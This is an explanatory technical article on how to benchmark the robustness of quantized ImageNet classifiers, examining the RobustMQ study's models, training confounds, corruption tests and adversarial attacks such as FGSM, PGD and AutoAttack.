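# Benchmarking the robustness of quantized neural networks on ImageNet

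## What quantization changes and what a robustness test measures

Quantization shrinks a neural network by storing its numbers in fewer bits. These numbers are the weights, which stay fixed after training, and the activations, which are the intermediate results the network computes for each image. Both are normally 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantization replaces them with integers of 8 bits or fewer so that the network can run on a phone, camera or drone. The number of bits per weight or activation is called the bit-width.

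A quantized network approximates the original and often classifies clean photographs about as accurately. Its accuracy is harder to predict when a photograph is blurred, deliberately altered to cause a mistake, or resized by a phone slightly differently from the training images. A classifier is robust to the extent that it keeps its accuracy under such changes, and published studies disagree on whether quantization improves or reduces robustness. In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested 36 quantized classifiers under all three kinds of change and reported that they were more robust than the originals to deliberate attacks but less robust to the other two.

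### The images

Their test images come from ImageNet. The full collection has over 14 million hand-labeled images in more than 20,000 categories, but in this field the name nearly always means a subset of 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. A yearly competition made that subset standard. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that more than fifty institutions took part from 2010 onward, all training their models on the same images and evaluating them on the same test.

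The ImageNet competition counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error by this measure fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 2.25 percent in 2017, compared with roughly 5 percent for a trained human. The organizers then retired the classification track. Clean ImageNet is thus largely solved for large networks, but the small networks that fit on devices still make many errors. Robustness tests use a stricter measure that counts only the single best guess, and the four unquantized small networks in RobustMQ score between 71 and 77 percent on it.

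### Rounding a number to a few bits

The main reasons to quantize a network are to save energy and memory. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, attribute most of a running network's energy use to multiply-and-add operations and moving data. Going from 32 to 8 bits cuts the memory needed to store the numbers by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

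The standard scheme lays an evenly spaced grid over the real numbers and stores only each number's position on the grid. Two formulas describe it, one for quantizing and one for getting an approximate real number back:

q = clamp( round(r / S) + Z, 0, 2^b − 1 )

r′ = S × (q − Z)

Here r is the original number, q the stored integer, b the bit-width and r′ the recovered number. The scale S is the distance between neighboring grid points. The zero-point Z is the integer that represents real zero, and the clamp moves any integer outside the grid to its nearest end. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, required an integer that represents real zero exactly, because networks often pad the borders of their arrays with zeros. RobustMQ reverses the sign of Z in these formulas and omits the clamp, though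 its text states the range of allowed integers.

Suppose the numbers in some layer run from −1 to 2. At 8 bits the grid has 256 points, so S is 3/255, or about 0.0118, and Z is 85. At 2 bits it has four points, S is 1, Z is 1, and the only available values are −1, 0, 1 and 2. Three numbers then fare as follows:

| Original | 8-bit integer | Recovered | Error | 2-bit integer | Recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
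| −0.62 | 32 | −0.6235 | 0.0035 | 0 | −1 | 0.38 |
| 0.31 | 111 | 0.3059 | 0.0041 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1.37 | 201 | 1.3647 | 0.0053 | 2 | 1 | 0.37 |

Rounding error is at most half a step, which is about 0.006 at 8 bits and 0.5 at 2 bits, but clipping error has no upper limit. A stray value of 2.6 is clipped to 2, an error of 0.6 at either bit-width. Widening the range to run from −1.5 to 3 would include 2.6 but make every step 50% larger. The effect is negligible at 8 bits. At 2 bits, the step grows from 1 to 1.5, and −0.62 now rounds to 0, which raises its error from 0.38 to 0.62. The choice of range therefore matters much more at 2 bits than at 8, and it is the main difference between quantization methods.

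Because all the numbers in an array share one scale, the hardware can multiply and add the small integers first and apply the scales once at the end. It keeps the running sums at 32 bits to avoid overflow. Much research simulates this arithmetic in floating point on ordinary graphics processors, rounding where the hardware would round. Nagel and colleagues warn that a simulation that handles some layers wrongly can produce different results from the hardware.

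### Quantizing after training or during it

Post-training quantization rounds the weights and activations of a trained network without retraining it. It needs no labels, and 500 to 1,000 sample images are usually enough to find the range of the activations. At 8 bits, accuracy tends to drop very little. In tests by Nagel and colleagues, the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, fell from 69.68 to 69.60 percent. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, it was 68.62 percent.

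Quantization can also fail completely. When the same team rounded MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, to 8 bits with no precautions, its accuracy fell from 71.72 to 0.12 percent, about what random guessing among 1,000 classes would score. Jacob and colleagues had already described the cause. Within one layer, the weights of different channels (the layer's parallel outputs) can differ in range by a factor of more than 100, and on a shared grid the channels with small weights lose nearly all their detail. Rescaling neighboring layers to even out the ranges brought MobileNetV2 back to 69.91 percent. Both versions used 8 bits, so a result for "8-bit MobileNetV2" means little unless the reader knows how its maker chose the grid.

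Quantization-aware training includes the rounding in training. The program keeps a full-precision copy of every weight, rounds it each time the network processes an image, and adjusts the copy to reduce the rounded network's errors. This takes labeled data, more computing and some tuning of settings, but it improves accuracy at low bit-widths. With activations at 4 bits and weights left unquantized, the best post-training method for choosing ranges that Nagel and colleagues compared gave ResNet18 an accuracy of 59.07 percent. Quantization-aware training reached 68.32 percent with both weights and activations at 4 bits. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still describes the two approaches in the same terms, although much of the work it surveys now concerns language models.

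RobustMQ covers only quantization-aware training, in which a network's weights can adjust to rounding during training. Its findings may not apply to networks quantized after training.

### Getting a gradient through a rounding step

The loss measures how wrong a network's answers are, and gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Rounding is a step function, so its derivative is zero between the jumps and undefined at them. If training used this exact derivative, almost every weight would receive a gradient of zero and the network would learn nothing.

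The usual solution is the straight-through estimator. The program rounds as normal when it computes the network's output. When it works backward to compute derivatives, it treats rounding inside the clipping range as if it left the number unchanged, with a derivative of 1. Outside that range, the derivative is 0. For example, the weight 0.31 from the table rounds to 0 on the 2-bit grid. If each step based on the estimated gradient adds 0.01 to the full-precision copy of the weight, the rounded weight stays at 0 at first. After twenty steps, the copy reaches 0.51, which rounds to 1.

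*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), which credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, calls this derivative "clearly a biased estimator" and adds that it has the right sign for a single layer but not necessarily through several. Song and colleagues find it coarse but still the most widely used method. At very low bit-widths, a weight near a jump may flip back and forth between two grid points and destabilize training. The biased derivative is also a problem in a robustness test, because most strong attacks follow derivatives back to the pixels of the image, and those derivatives have to pass through every rounded activation.

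### DoReFa, PACT and LSQ

Xiao and colleagues quantized their networks by three methods, which differ in how they set the grid.

*DoReFa-Net* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2016) quantizes with a fixed rule. It limits activations to the range from 0 to 1 and divides that range into 2^b − 1 equal steps. For weights, it applies the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes large values together, divides by the largest result in the layer, and rounds to a grid from −1 to 1.

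In *PACT* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2018), the network learns the clipping range of its activations. Each layer has a clipping level α. Activations below 0 become 0, those above α become α, and those in between are rounded to an evenly spaced grid. Gradient descent adjusts α along with the weights, with a penalty that discourages large values of α. PACT quantizes the weights using DoReFa's rule.

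*Learned Step Size Quantization* (LSQ; Esser, McKinstry and colleagues, 2019) learns the step size directly, with one step size for each layer's weights and another for its activations. Its gradient for the step size grows in magnitude as a value nears the point where rounding switches to the next level. A value at 0.4 of a step contributes −0.4 to this gradient and a value at 0.6 contributes +0.4, whereas PACT's gradient for its clipping level α is zero for both values if they lie below α.

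That last zero is the derivative with respect to α in the equations of Choi and colleagues. The derivative with respect to the activation is 1 between 0 and α, and it carries the learning signal to earlier layers and would carry an attack's gradient back to the image. Xiao and colleagues seem to confuse the two when they write that PACT "has no gradient below the clip point" and that this can make gradients vanish during training.

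A "2-bit network" made by any of these methods is not entirely 2-bit. Choi and colleagues leave the first and last layers unquantized, Zhou and colleagues mostly leave the weights of both unquantized, and Esser and colleagues keep both layers at 8 bits, because rounding these layers coarsely reduces accuracy too much. All three methods are old by 2026. Song and colleagues list successors to LSQ that also learn an offset for the quantization grid or space its points unevenly, but RobustMQ's results do not cover them.

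### Three families of noise and one way of scoring them

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an image that makes a given network misclassify it. The simplest example, the fast gradient sign method, computes once how the loss depends on each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the loss. That amount is the perturbation budget, ε. In RobustMQ, a budget of half a brightness step, on a scale of 255 steps, reduced the unquantized ResNet18's accuracy from 71.06 percent to 26.36 percent.

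Natural corruptions are simulated image defects, such as motion blur, made without reference to any network. Systematic noise comes from software. Two image libraries can decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixel values because they implement one decoding step differently. A network trained with one library may run on a device that uses the other.

To score any of these, a tester first needs the clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. The relative accuracy drop is the accuracy lost under a noise, divided by the clean accuracy:

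relative drop = (clean accuracy − accuracy under noise) / clean accuracy

Xiao and colleagues give this quantity a different name for each family of noise, but the formula is the same. In their ResNet18 results, averaged over 15 natural corruptions, the unquantized network's accuracy fell from 71.06 to 32.78 percent, a loss of 38.28 points and a relative drop of 53.87 percent. The 2-bit DoReFa version fell from 62.31 to 23.30 percent, a loss of 39.01 points and a relative drop of 62.61 percent. The two networks lost nearly the same number of points, but the 2-bit network's relative drop was clearly larger because its loss was divided by a lower starting accuracy.

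The relative drop in accuracy is misleading on its own and needs to be reported with the clean and corrupted accuracies. A classifier that gave the same answer for every image would score about 0.1 percent on both clean and corrupted images, so it would have a perfect relative drop of zero.

### What a fair test requires

Five principles follow from all this.

1. The dataset should be realistic, with enough images and classes to resemble use. ImageNet is a fair minimum for photographs.
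2. The test should include several kinds of noise, since a network can gain on one and lose on another.
3. The attacks should be strong enough to succeed. If a weak attack fails, the tester has learned about the attack and very little about the network.
4. Only the bit-width should change between the networks compared. Esser and colleagues trained their 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks for 90 further passes through the data and their 8-bit ones for a single pass. Their 4-bit ResNet-18 ended at 71.1 percent, above the 70.5 of the full-precision network it started from, and nothing in those two figures can separate the effect of rounding from the effect of the extra training. A matched control, meaning a floating-point network given the same further training and image pre-processing, would separate them.
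5. Each score should come with its uncertainty. For an accuracy near 71 percent on 50,000 images, the luck of which images were in the set is worth about 0.4 points either way at the usual 95 percent level. Training the same network twice adds variation of its own, which is why Nagel and colleagues average their results over several runs.

Xiao and colleagues built their benchmark because they found that earlier studies of quantized networks tested too few sources of noise and relied on small datasets, such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes). A shorter paper from the same group, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models*, attributes the "inconclusive findings" of the earlier literature to these two gaps. Their criticism does not cover matched training or uncertainty, and RobustMQ's accuracy tables give a single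 figure for each network, with no interval around it.

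## Choosing the models and the floating-point baseline

For RobustMQ, Xiao and colleagues combined four architectures with three quantization methods and four bit-widths to make 48 quantized networks. They compared each with its floating-point baseline, the unquantized network from which its training started. Twelve of the quantized networks never learned to classify images properly, so the benchmark's findings come from the other 36.

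### Architectures and methods

ResNet18 and ResNet50 belong to one family and differ mainly in size, so comparing them shows whether a larger network is more robust to noise. RegNetX600M came from an automated search for efficient designs and divides a layer's channels into groups that it processes in parallel. MobileNetV2 filters each channel separately and then mixes the channels in a second step that takes little computation. Both RegNetX600M and MobileNetV2 suit small devices. All four networks are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image. RobustMQ leaves out vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on every other.

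Testing several quantization methods helps distinguish the effects of low precision from those of a particular method. RobustMQ tests three methods, DoReFa, PACT and LSQ, but they are not fully independent because PACT uses DoReFa's rule for quantizing weights.

The quantization method affects clean accuracy less than the original papers suggest. In *MQBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2021) retrained networks at 4 bits with six methods under a single training recipe. Earlier papers had put LSQ 5.3 points ahead of DoReFa on ResNet-50, but under the common recipe all six methods were within 1.1 points of each other. Li and colleagues attribute about 80 percent of LSQ's reported advantage to better training. No method came first on all five architectures they tried.

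MobileNetV2 is an exception, because DoReFa failed on it in both benchmarks. Li and colleagues trace the failure to DoReFa's fixed rule of clipping every activation at 1. In most ResNet layers the activations span a range of less than 1, so clipping loses little. The range is much wider in networks designed for phones, and in EfficientNet-Lite0, a relative of MobileNetV2, it can reach from −10 to 10. These networks filter channels separately, so each channel can have a different range, and values also build up as each block adds its output to its input. Extra bits make the steps between 0 and 1 finer, but values above 1 are still clipped, which would explain why RobustMQ's DoReFa versions of MobileNetV2 failed even at 8 bits.

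### Bit-widths and clean accuracy

RobustMQ covers 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits. Xiao and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent, on unaltered ImageNet validation images, with "NC" for networks that did not converge:

| Architecture | Method | 2-bit | 4-bit | 6-bit | 8-bit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | DoReFa | 62.31 | 70.60 | 71.15 | 71.51 | 71.06 |
| ResNet18 | PACT | NC | 70.41 | 71.17 | 71.43 | 71.06 |
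| ResNet18 | LSQ | 65.97 | 70.52 | 71.10 | 71.31 | 71.06 |
| ResNet50 | DoReFa | NC | 76.81 | 77.11 | 77.01 | 76.63 |
| ResNet50 | PACT | NC | 76.80 | 77.02 | 77.06 | 76.63 |
| ResNet50 | LSQ | 69.83 | 76.99 | 77.36 | 77.54 | 76.63 |
| RegNetX600M | DoReFa | NC | 72.70 | 73.79 | 74.00 | 73.55 |
| RegNetX600M | PACT | NC | 72.16 | 73.80 | 74.05 | 73.55 |
| RegNetX600M | LSQ | NC | 72.54 | 73.64 | 73.77 | 73.55 |
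| MobileNetV2 | DoReFa | NC | NC | NC | NC | 72.62 |
| MobileNetV2 | PACT | NC | 70.41 | 72.52 | 72.70 | 72.62 |
| MobileNetV2 | LSQ | NC | 70.32 | 72.05 | 72.40 | 72.62 |

No converged network lost more than 2.3 points at 4 bits and above, while the three that converged at 2 bits lost between 5 and 9 points. Two bits is also furthest from ordinary use. Li and colleagues concentrated on 8 and 4 bits because general-purpose hardware cannot run 3-bit networks and most methods failed to converge at 2 bits under that hardware's constraints.

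### The missing 2-bit networks

Nine of the twelve failures are 2-bit networks, and the other three are MobileNetV2 with DoReFa at 4, 6 and 8 bits. ResNet18 with PACT at 2 bits reached only 2.61 percent accuracy on clean images. Xiao and colleagues reasonably excluded all twelve from the robustness tests, because the networks' accuracy was already too low to measure a meaningful drop. But that leaves 2-bit results in RobustMQ only for ResNet18 with DoReFa or LSQ and ResNet50 with LSQ. It has none for RegNetX600M or MobileNetV2, the architectures best suited to small devices.

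Such gaps can distort a trend across bit-widths, because the averages at different bit-widths cover different networks. One example is worst-case adversarial accuracy, the share of images a network classifies correctly under every attack in a set. Across all converged networks, the average of Xiao and colleagues' figures rises only slightly, from 5.94 percent at 4 bits to 6.80 percent at 2 bits. Across the three networks that have results at both bit-widths, it rises from 3.95 to 6.80 percent. The 4-bit average over all networks is higher because it includes some strong performers with no 2-bit counterpart, such as ResNet50 with PACT at 13.71 percent. A different set of failures could have produced a false rise. A trend should therefore follow the same pairs of architecture and method across all bit-widths.

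Pairing does not remove the selection, because it still includes only the three networks that could be trained at 2 bits. Whatever made that possible, perhaps a narrow range of activations, may also affect how they respond to noise, so their results may not carry over to the other nine.

Excluding the failed networks also hides the practical risk that a network will not converge. The three that converged average 66 percent accuracy on clean images. If the eight failed 2-bit networks with no published accuracy did no better than guessing, the average over all twelve would be about 17 percent. A benchmark should therefore report how many networks converged as well as how robust they were.

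A network's failure to converge does not prove that the bit-width is too low. Earlier work reported 61.4 percent accuracy for a 4-bit MobileNetV2 with PACT, and Li and colleagues reached 70.7 percent with the same method and bit-width by training it differently. "Not converged" therefore describes a combination of network, method, bit-width and training recipe. Before attributing a failure to the bit-width, a tester should try several learning rates and report the results.

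### The training recipe

Xiao and colleagues do not state how long they trained their networks or at what learning rate, but the recipe of Li and colleagues gives an idea of usual practice. They start from a trained floating-point network and fine-tune it with rounding switched on for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. The learning rate rises during the first epoch and then falls along a cosine curve. Its starting value is 0.004 for the ResNets and 0.01 for MobileNetV2. Training MobileNetV2 for 150 epochs would have improved its accuracy further.

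The program also crops and flips each training image at random and makes small random changes to its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. It applies label smoothing of 0.1, which takes a tenth of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it over all classes.

Any part of this training could change robustness, even without rounding. Random changes in brightness and contrast resemble two of the 15 corruptions in RobustMQ. Label smoothing makes a network less confident in its answers, and Xiao and colleagues list it among the methods used to defend networks against attack. If the quantized networks had this training and the baseline did not, a difference in robustness could come from either the training or the rounding.

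### The matched control

Quantization-aware training thus changes both the bit-width and the amount and kind of training. The change in training appears to have affected RobustMQ's clean accuracies. Ten of the eleven converged 8-bit networks beat their baseline, with ResNet18 under DoReFa scoring 71.51 percent against 71.06 and ResNet50 under LSQ scoring 77.54 against 76.63. The eleven networks share four baselines and one set of test images, so they are not independent trials, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

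The 8-bit networks that Xiao and colleagues retrained for RobustMQ gained 0.25 to 0.91 points, most likely because of the extra training, since rounding alone slightly lowers accuracy. MQBench's *Image Classification Benchmark* starts from a ResNet18 and a ResNet50 with the same clean accuracies as RobustMQ's baselines, 71.06 and 76.63 percent, so they may well be the same networks. Post-training quantization, which rounded them to 8 bits without retraining, gave 70.88 to 70.93 percent for ResNet18 and 76.49 to 76.58 percent for ResNet50, a loss of up to 0.18 points. Rounding during training might itself help a little, since the errors it introduces can make a network less likely to memorize its training images, and the published figures are not enough to rule this out.

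A matched control can. To make one, the tester copies the baseline and repeats the fine-tuning with the same images, alterations, labels, learning rates and number of epochs, but with rounding switched off. The difference between the quantized network and the original baseline then splits into two parts:

quantized − baseline = (quantized − control) + (control − baseline)

The first bracket is the effect of rounding and the second is the effect of extra training. The same equation works for accuracy on clean, attacked or corrupted images. As a rough illustration, suppose that rounding ResNet18 to 8 bits lowers its accuracy by 0.15 points after fine-tuning, the same drop as without fine-tuning. The control for the DoReFa version would then score about 71.66 percent. The quantized network's apparent gain of 0.45 points would combine a 0.60-point gain from extra training with a 0.15-point loss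 from rounding.

The control must also use the same image decoding and resizing software, and RobustMQ's resizing results suggest that its baseline did not. One control per architecture is enough if all methods share a recipe, so RobustMQ would have needed four networks in addition to its 48. Repeating each training run would show how much of any measured difference is due to chance.

A training recipe tuned for quantized networks may suit a floating-point network badly and make the control too weak. Li and colleagues, for example, chose their learning rates and other settings by trying them on quantized networks. A tester can address this problem by tuning the control with the same effort and also reporting the original baseline.

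Without controls, RobustMQ's comparisons among 4, 6 and 8 bits are safer than its comparisons with the 32-bit baselines, because Xiao and colleagues describe their settings as consistent across the benchmark and all the quantized networks had at least some further training. The headline claim that quantized networks resist attacks better than floating-point ones is the kind that most needs a control.

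### Quantizing without retraining

Post-training quantization removes most of this problem, because the original network serves as the control. Results still depend heavily on the method, as clean accuracies from MQBench show. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the simplest way of choosing ranges left ResNet18 at 52.25 percent and MobileNetV2 at 27.61 percent. AdaRound, which learns whether to round each weight up or down, brought them to 70.35 and 71.82 percent. With a method called QDrop, MobileNetV2 reached 53.47 percent even with 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations.

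Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, tested such networks on corrupted ImageNet images. They rounded the weights of a ResNet50 and three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, to 4 bits, left the activations alone and used no sample images to set the grid. Clean accuracy fell by less than a point in every case. For DeiT-Small they also report accuracy under four corruptions at the highest of five severities: reduced contrast and three kinds of pixel noise. Reduced contrast did the most damage, taking the quantized network to 33.84 percent against 39.46 for the original. The averages in the last column combine their separate figures for the 32-bit and 4-bit networks:

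| DeiT-Small weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Average under four corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 79.85 | 34.0 |
| 4-bit | 78.94 | 29.5 |
| 3-bit | 73.61 | 12.1 |
| 2-bit | 4.61 | 0.2 |

At 3 bits the network lost about 6 points on clean images and 22 on corrupted ones, so testing only on clean images would badly understate the damage. The size of the effect is probably not typical, because Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues chose the corruptions with the largest drops, whereas RobustMQ averages 15 corruptions over five severities.

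Their ResNet50 hardly changed under corruption, falling from 19.83 to 19.68 percent under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. This is weak evidence about quantized convolutional networks, because the file shrank only from 97.79 to 91.02 MB. Storing all the weights at 4 bits would reduce a ResNet50 to about an eighth of its original size. Rounding only the final classification layer, which has about 2 million weights, would shrink that layer from roughly 8 MB to 1 MB. This is close to the reported saving, so the convolutional layers apparently stayed at full precision.

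Results from the same network show why controls matter. To repair the damage from rounding, Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues added a small trainable correction to the final layer and trained it for five epochs on 5 percent of ImageNet's clean training images. Accuracy under impulse noise rose from 19.68 to 27.04 percent with no change in bit-width. Rounding had lowered accuracy by only 0.15 points, so nearly all of the gain must have come from something other than repairing that damage. Adding the same correction to the unquantized network would have shown how much of the gain was related to quantization.

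### Vision transformers at lower precision

Transformers degrade more when the activations are rounded too. In *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, Kuang and Wong (2026) quantized four small transformers after training and averaged the results over three random seeds. All four have the same architecture and differ only in how they were trained. "ImageNet-22k" here means that a model was trained on a larger ImageNet collection before the usual 1,000 classes.

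| Network | 32-bit | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-Small, ImageNet-22k | 82.70 | 82.59 | 81.38 | 65.29 |
| ViT-Small, ImageNet-22k | 81.34 | 81.15 | 80.27 | 64.81 |
| DeiT3-Small, 1,000 classes only | 81.30 | 81.21 | 80.14 | 66.87 |
| DeiT-Small, 1,000 classes only | 79.79 | 79.71 | 78.83 | 67.93 |

The network that performs worst at 32 bits performs best at 4 bits. Training history therefore affects how well a network tolerates rounding, and a benchmark with one baseline per architecture cannot show this. Even before quantization, accuracy varies between networks with the same architecture. The ResNet50 baseline scores 76.63 percent in RobustMQ and 80.38 percent in *Recti-Q*.

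Kuang and Wong then tested whether the networks could tell when an image belonged to none of the 1,000 classes. They treated a network's confidence in its best guess as a sign that an image was familiar, and scored how well this separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Going from 32 to 4 bits reduced the average score by 15.0% for ViT and 19.2% for DeiT3 when the networks had trained on ImageNet-22k, and by 9.5% and 12.0% when they had trained only on the 1,000 classes. They suggest that training on very large datasets may make networks more fragile at low precision, and that altering images in varied ways during training may help. These results are far from settled, because the study compared so few networks and the two DeiT3 versions differed in several aspects of their training.

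Their test uses unfamiliar images and does not measure resistance to corruption or attack. It and *Recti-Q* both extend RobustMQ's range of networks, but neither covers adversarial attacks or changes in image software, so they do not repeat all three of RobustMQ's families of noise.

Bit-width alone is not enough to describe a quantized model. DeiT-Small with 4-bit weights scores 78.94 percent in *Recti-Q*, where the activations stay unrounded. In the test by Kuang and Wong, the same model with 4-bit weights scores 74.83 percent with 8-bit activations and 67.93 percent with 4-bit activations. Work on other kinds of model supports the same conclusion. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), on language models, treats a label such as "INT4" as insufficient without the method, the sample data, the layers left out, the software and the hardware. *LoopQ* (2026), a benchmark for models that control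 robots, holds the trained network, the quantized layers and the sample data fixed, so that only the quantization method varies.

### Simulated rounding and integer execution

Most of these accuracies come from floating-point simulations of the integer arithmetic that a device would use. For one output of a layer, with the scales S and zero-points Z of the weights (w) and activations (x), the device computes:

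y = S_w × S_x × Σ (q_w − Z_w)(q_x − Z_x)

The simulation multiplies each integer by its scale before adding, while the device adds first and then multiplies. The results would be identical in exact arithmetic, but floating-point sums carry tiny errors, and Li and colleagues call the resulting disparity small and unavoidable. The disparity can grow when the next layer rounds the result. With steps of 0.1, for example, 0.2499999 becomes 0.2 and 0.2500001 becomes 0.3. An attack that barely succeeds in simulation could therefore fail on the device, or vice versa.

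Larger differences arise when the simulation rounds fewer operations than the device does. Deployment software usually merges batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs, into the layer's weights before rounding them, while research code often keeps it separate. Li and colleagues tried five ways of merging it in a 4-bit ResNet-18. With PACT, four failed to converge and the fifth reduced accuracy from 70.5 to 67.8 percent. With LSQ, all five worked, and the best reduced accuracy by only 0.3 points. Devices may also round the values carried by a network's shortcut connections. This reduced the accuracy of a 4-bit MobileNetV2 with LSQ from 70.6 to 67.0 percent.

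Li and colleagues then applied the full rules of five deployment libraries, and accuracy fell in 93 percent of the cases. TVM, a library for phone-type processors, requires every scale to be a power of two, and under its rules the accuracy of a 4-bit ResNet-18 with PACT fell to 57.5 percent. Even these figures come from simulations of the libraries' rules, not from the chips. *VLAQuantBench* (2026), another robot benchmark, acknowledges this limit and presents its results as estimates of accuracy, not of speed on integer hardware. Software can also run a model at a different precision from the one on its label. *LoopQ* gives the example of a file with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations that the program llama.cpp runs with 8-bit routines, which round the activations as well.

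Xiao and colleagues almost certainly attacked simulated networks, because their attacks need gradients and ordinary integer code doesn't provide them. Simulation is the practical way to create attacked images. A tester can then run both the attacked and the corrupted images through the integer version on the device and count how many predictions change.

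## Running adversarial attacks on a quantized network

Before creating an attacked image, a tester has to decide what the attacker knows, how to measure the size of a change to an image, and how large a change to allow. These choices make up the threat model, and a robustness score has no clear meaning without them.

### The threat model

A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients from them. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the predicted classes. Xiao and colleagues used white-box attacks to represent the strongest adversary. This is a sensible assumption for a network that ships inside a product, because its architecture and weights may not stay secret. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, considered an attacker who has temporary access to a device and sees only its outputs. Even this attacker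 could train a usable copy of the network.

The size of a change is a norm of δ, the list of differences between the attacked image and the original. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. RobustMQ uses three norms:

- ℓ∞ is the largest single difference, max |δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- ℓ1 is the sum of all the differences, Σ |δᵢ|.

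Each norm has a small, a middle and a large budget. Xiao and colleagues print only the small ℓ∞ budget, 0.5/255. It matches the one in an earlier benchmark of unquantized networks by Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, which shares two authors with RobustMQ, so the other budgets may match as well:

| Norm | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.5/255 | 2/255 | 8/255 |
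| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| ℓ1 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |

Shifting every value in an image by 0.5/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.76 and an ℓ1 norm of 295. The small ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets therefore allow less total change, but the attacker can concentrate it on the pixels that most affect the network's output.

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255 is half of one brightness step. Ordinary image files store only whole steps from 0 to 255, so an attacker who can only give the device an image file could not deliver such an attack exactly as computed. Scores at this budget show how sensitive a network is to tiny changes in its input, but they are weak evidence of the risk from someone who can change pixels by several steps.

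### FGSM and PGD

In symbols, the single step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, f the network and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each pixel value, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each entry. The program then clips any pixel value outside the range 0 to 1.

Small changes are effective because there are so many of them. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the step would raise it by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If those 150,528 values averaged 0.01 and ε were 0.5/255, the loss would rise by about 3. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, this would cut a probability of 90 percent to about 4.5 percent.

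Real networks are curved, so the gradient at the original image may point the wrong way a short distance from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats this update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 versions follow the same procedure with a different step and projection. On the unquantized ResNet18 in RobustMQ, PGD left about half as many images correctly classified as FGSM did with the same ℓ∞ budget.

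The strength of a PGD attack depends partly on the number and size of its steps. Tang and colleagues used 20 steps of 3ε/40, so a pixel can move at most 1.5ε in total, while the allowed range is 2ε wide. If the random starting points are evenly spread, about a quarter of the pixels start too far from a given edge of the range to reach it. Xiao and colleagues do not report the number or size of their steps.

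### What AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the tester has fewer chances to choose badly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* lists the parts, which work in different ways:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss adjusts its own step size as it goes. It accepts any wrong answer.
- Targeted Auto-PGD pushes the image toward particular wrong classes. Its loss compares differences between the network's output scores, so multiplying every score by the same number has no effect. This helps against very confident networks, for which the cross-entropy gradient can become too small to use.
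- Targeted FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that carries the image into another class.
- Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs the network's output scores but no gradients.

Square Attack is especially useful on quantized networks because it does not depend on an approximate derivative for rounding. FAB may add less. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omitted it because it was much less effective than the other attacks against the networks tested.

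### Attacking the rounded network

An attack exploits the weaknesses of the network used to compute it. Creating one set of attacked images on the floating-point baseline and testing every quantized version on them saves time, but this is a transfer attack and can badly overstate the quantized networks' robustness.

*ODG-Q* (Tao and Wong, 2022) reports that an ImageNet ResNet-18 with 4-bit weights and activations classified 69.9 percent of clean images correctly. White-box PGD with 20 steps lowered this to 40.5 percent at a budget of one brightness step and 17.5 percent at two. Black-box PGD, which takes its gradients from another network, lowered it only to 61.8 and 55.3 percent. Testing only with the black-box images would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by 21 points at the smaller budget and 38 at the larger. A comparison with a baseline is also biased toward the quantized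 network if the baseline's attack images are computed on the baseline itself but the quantized network's are computed on another network.

Computing the attack on the quantized network requires a gradient through every rounding step, which the straight-through estimator can approximate, as in quantization-aware training. The attack keeps the weights and the quantization grid fixed, runs the image through the network with normal rounding, and uses the estimator to backpropagate to the pixels. Running the attacked image through the quantized network again shows whether the prediction has changed.

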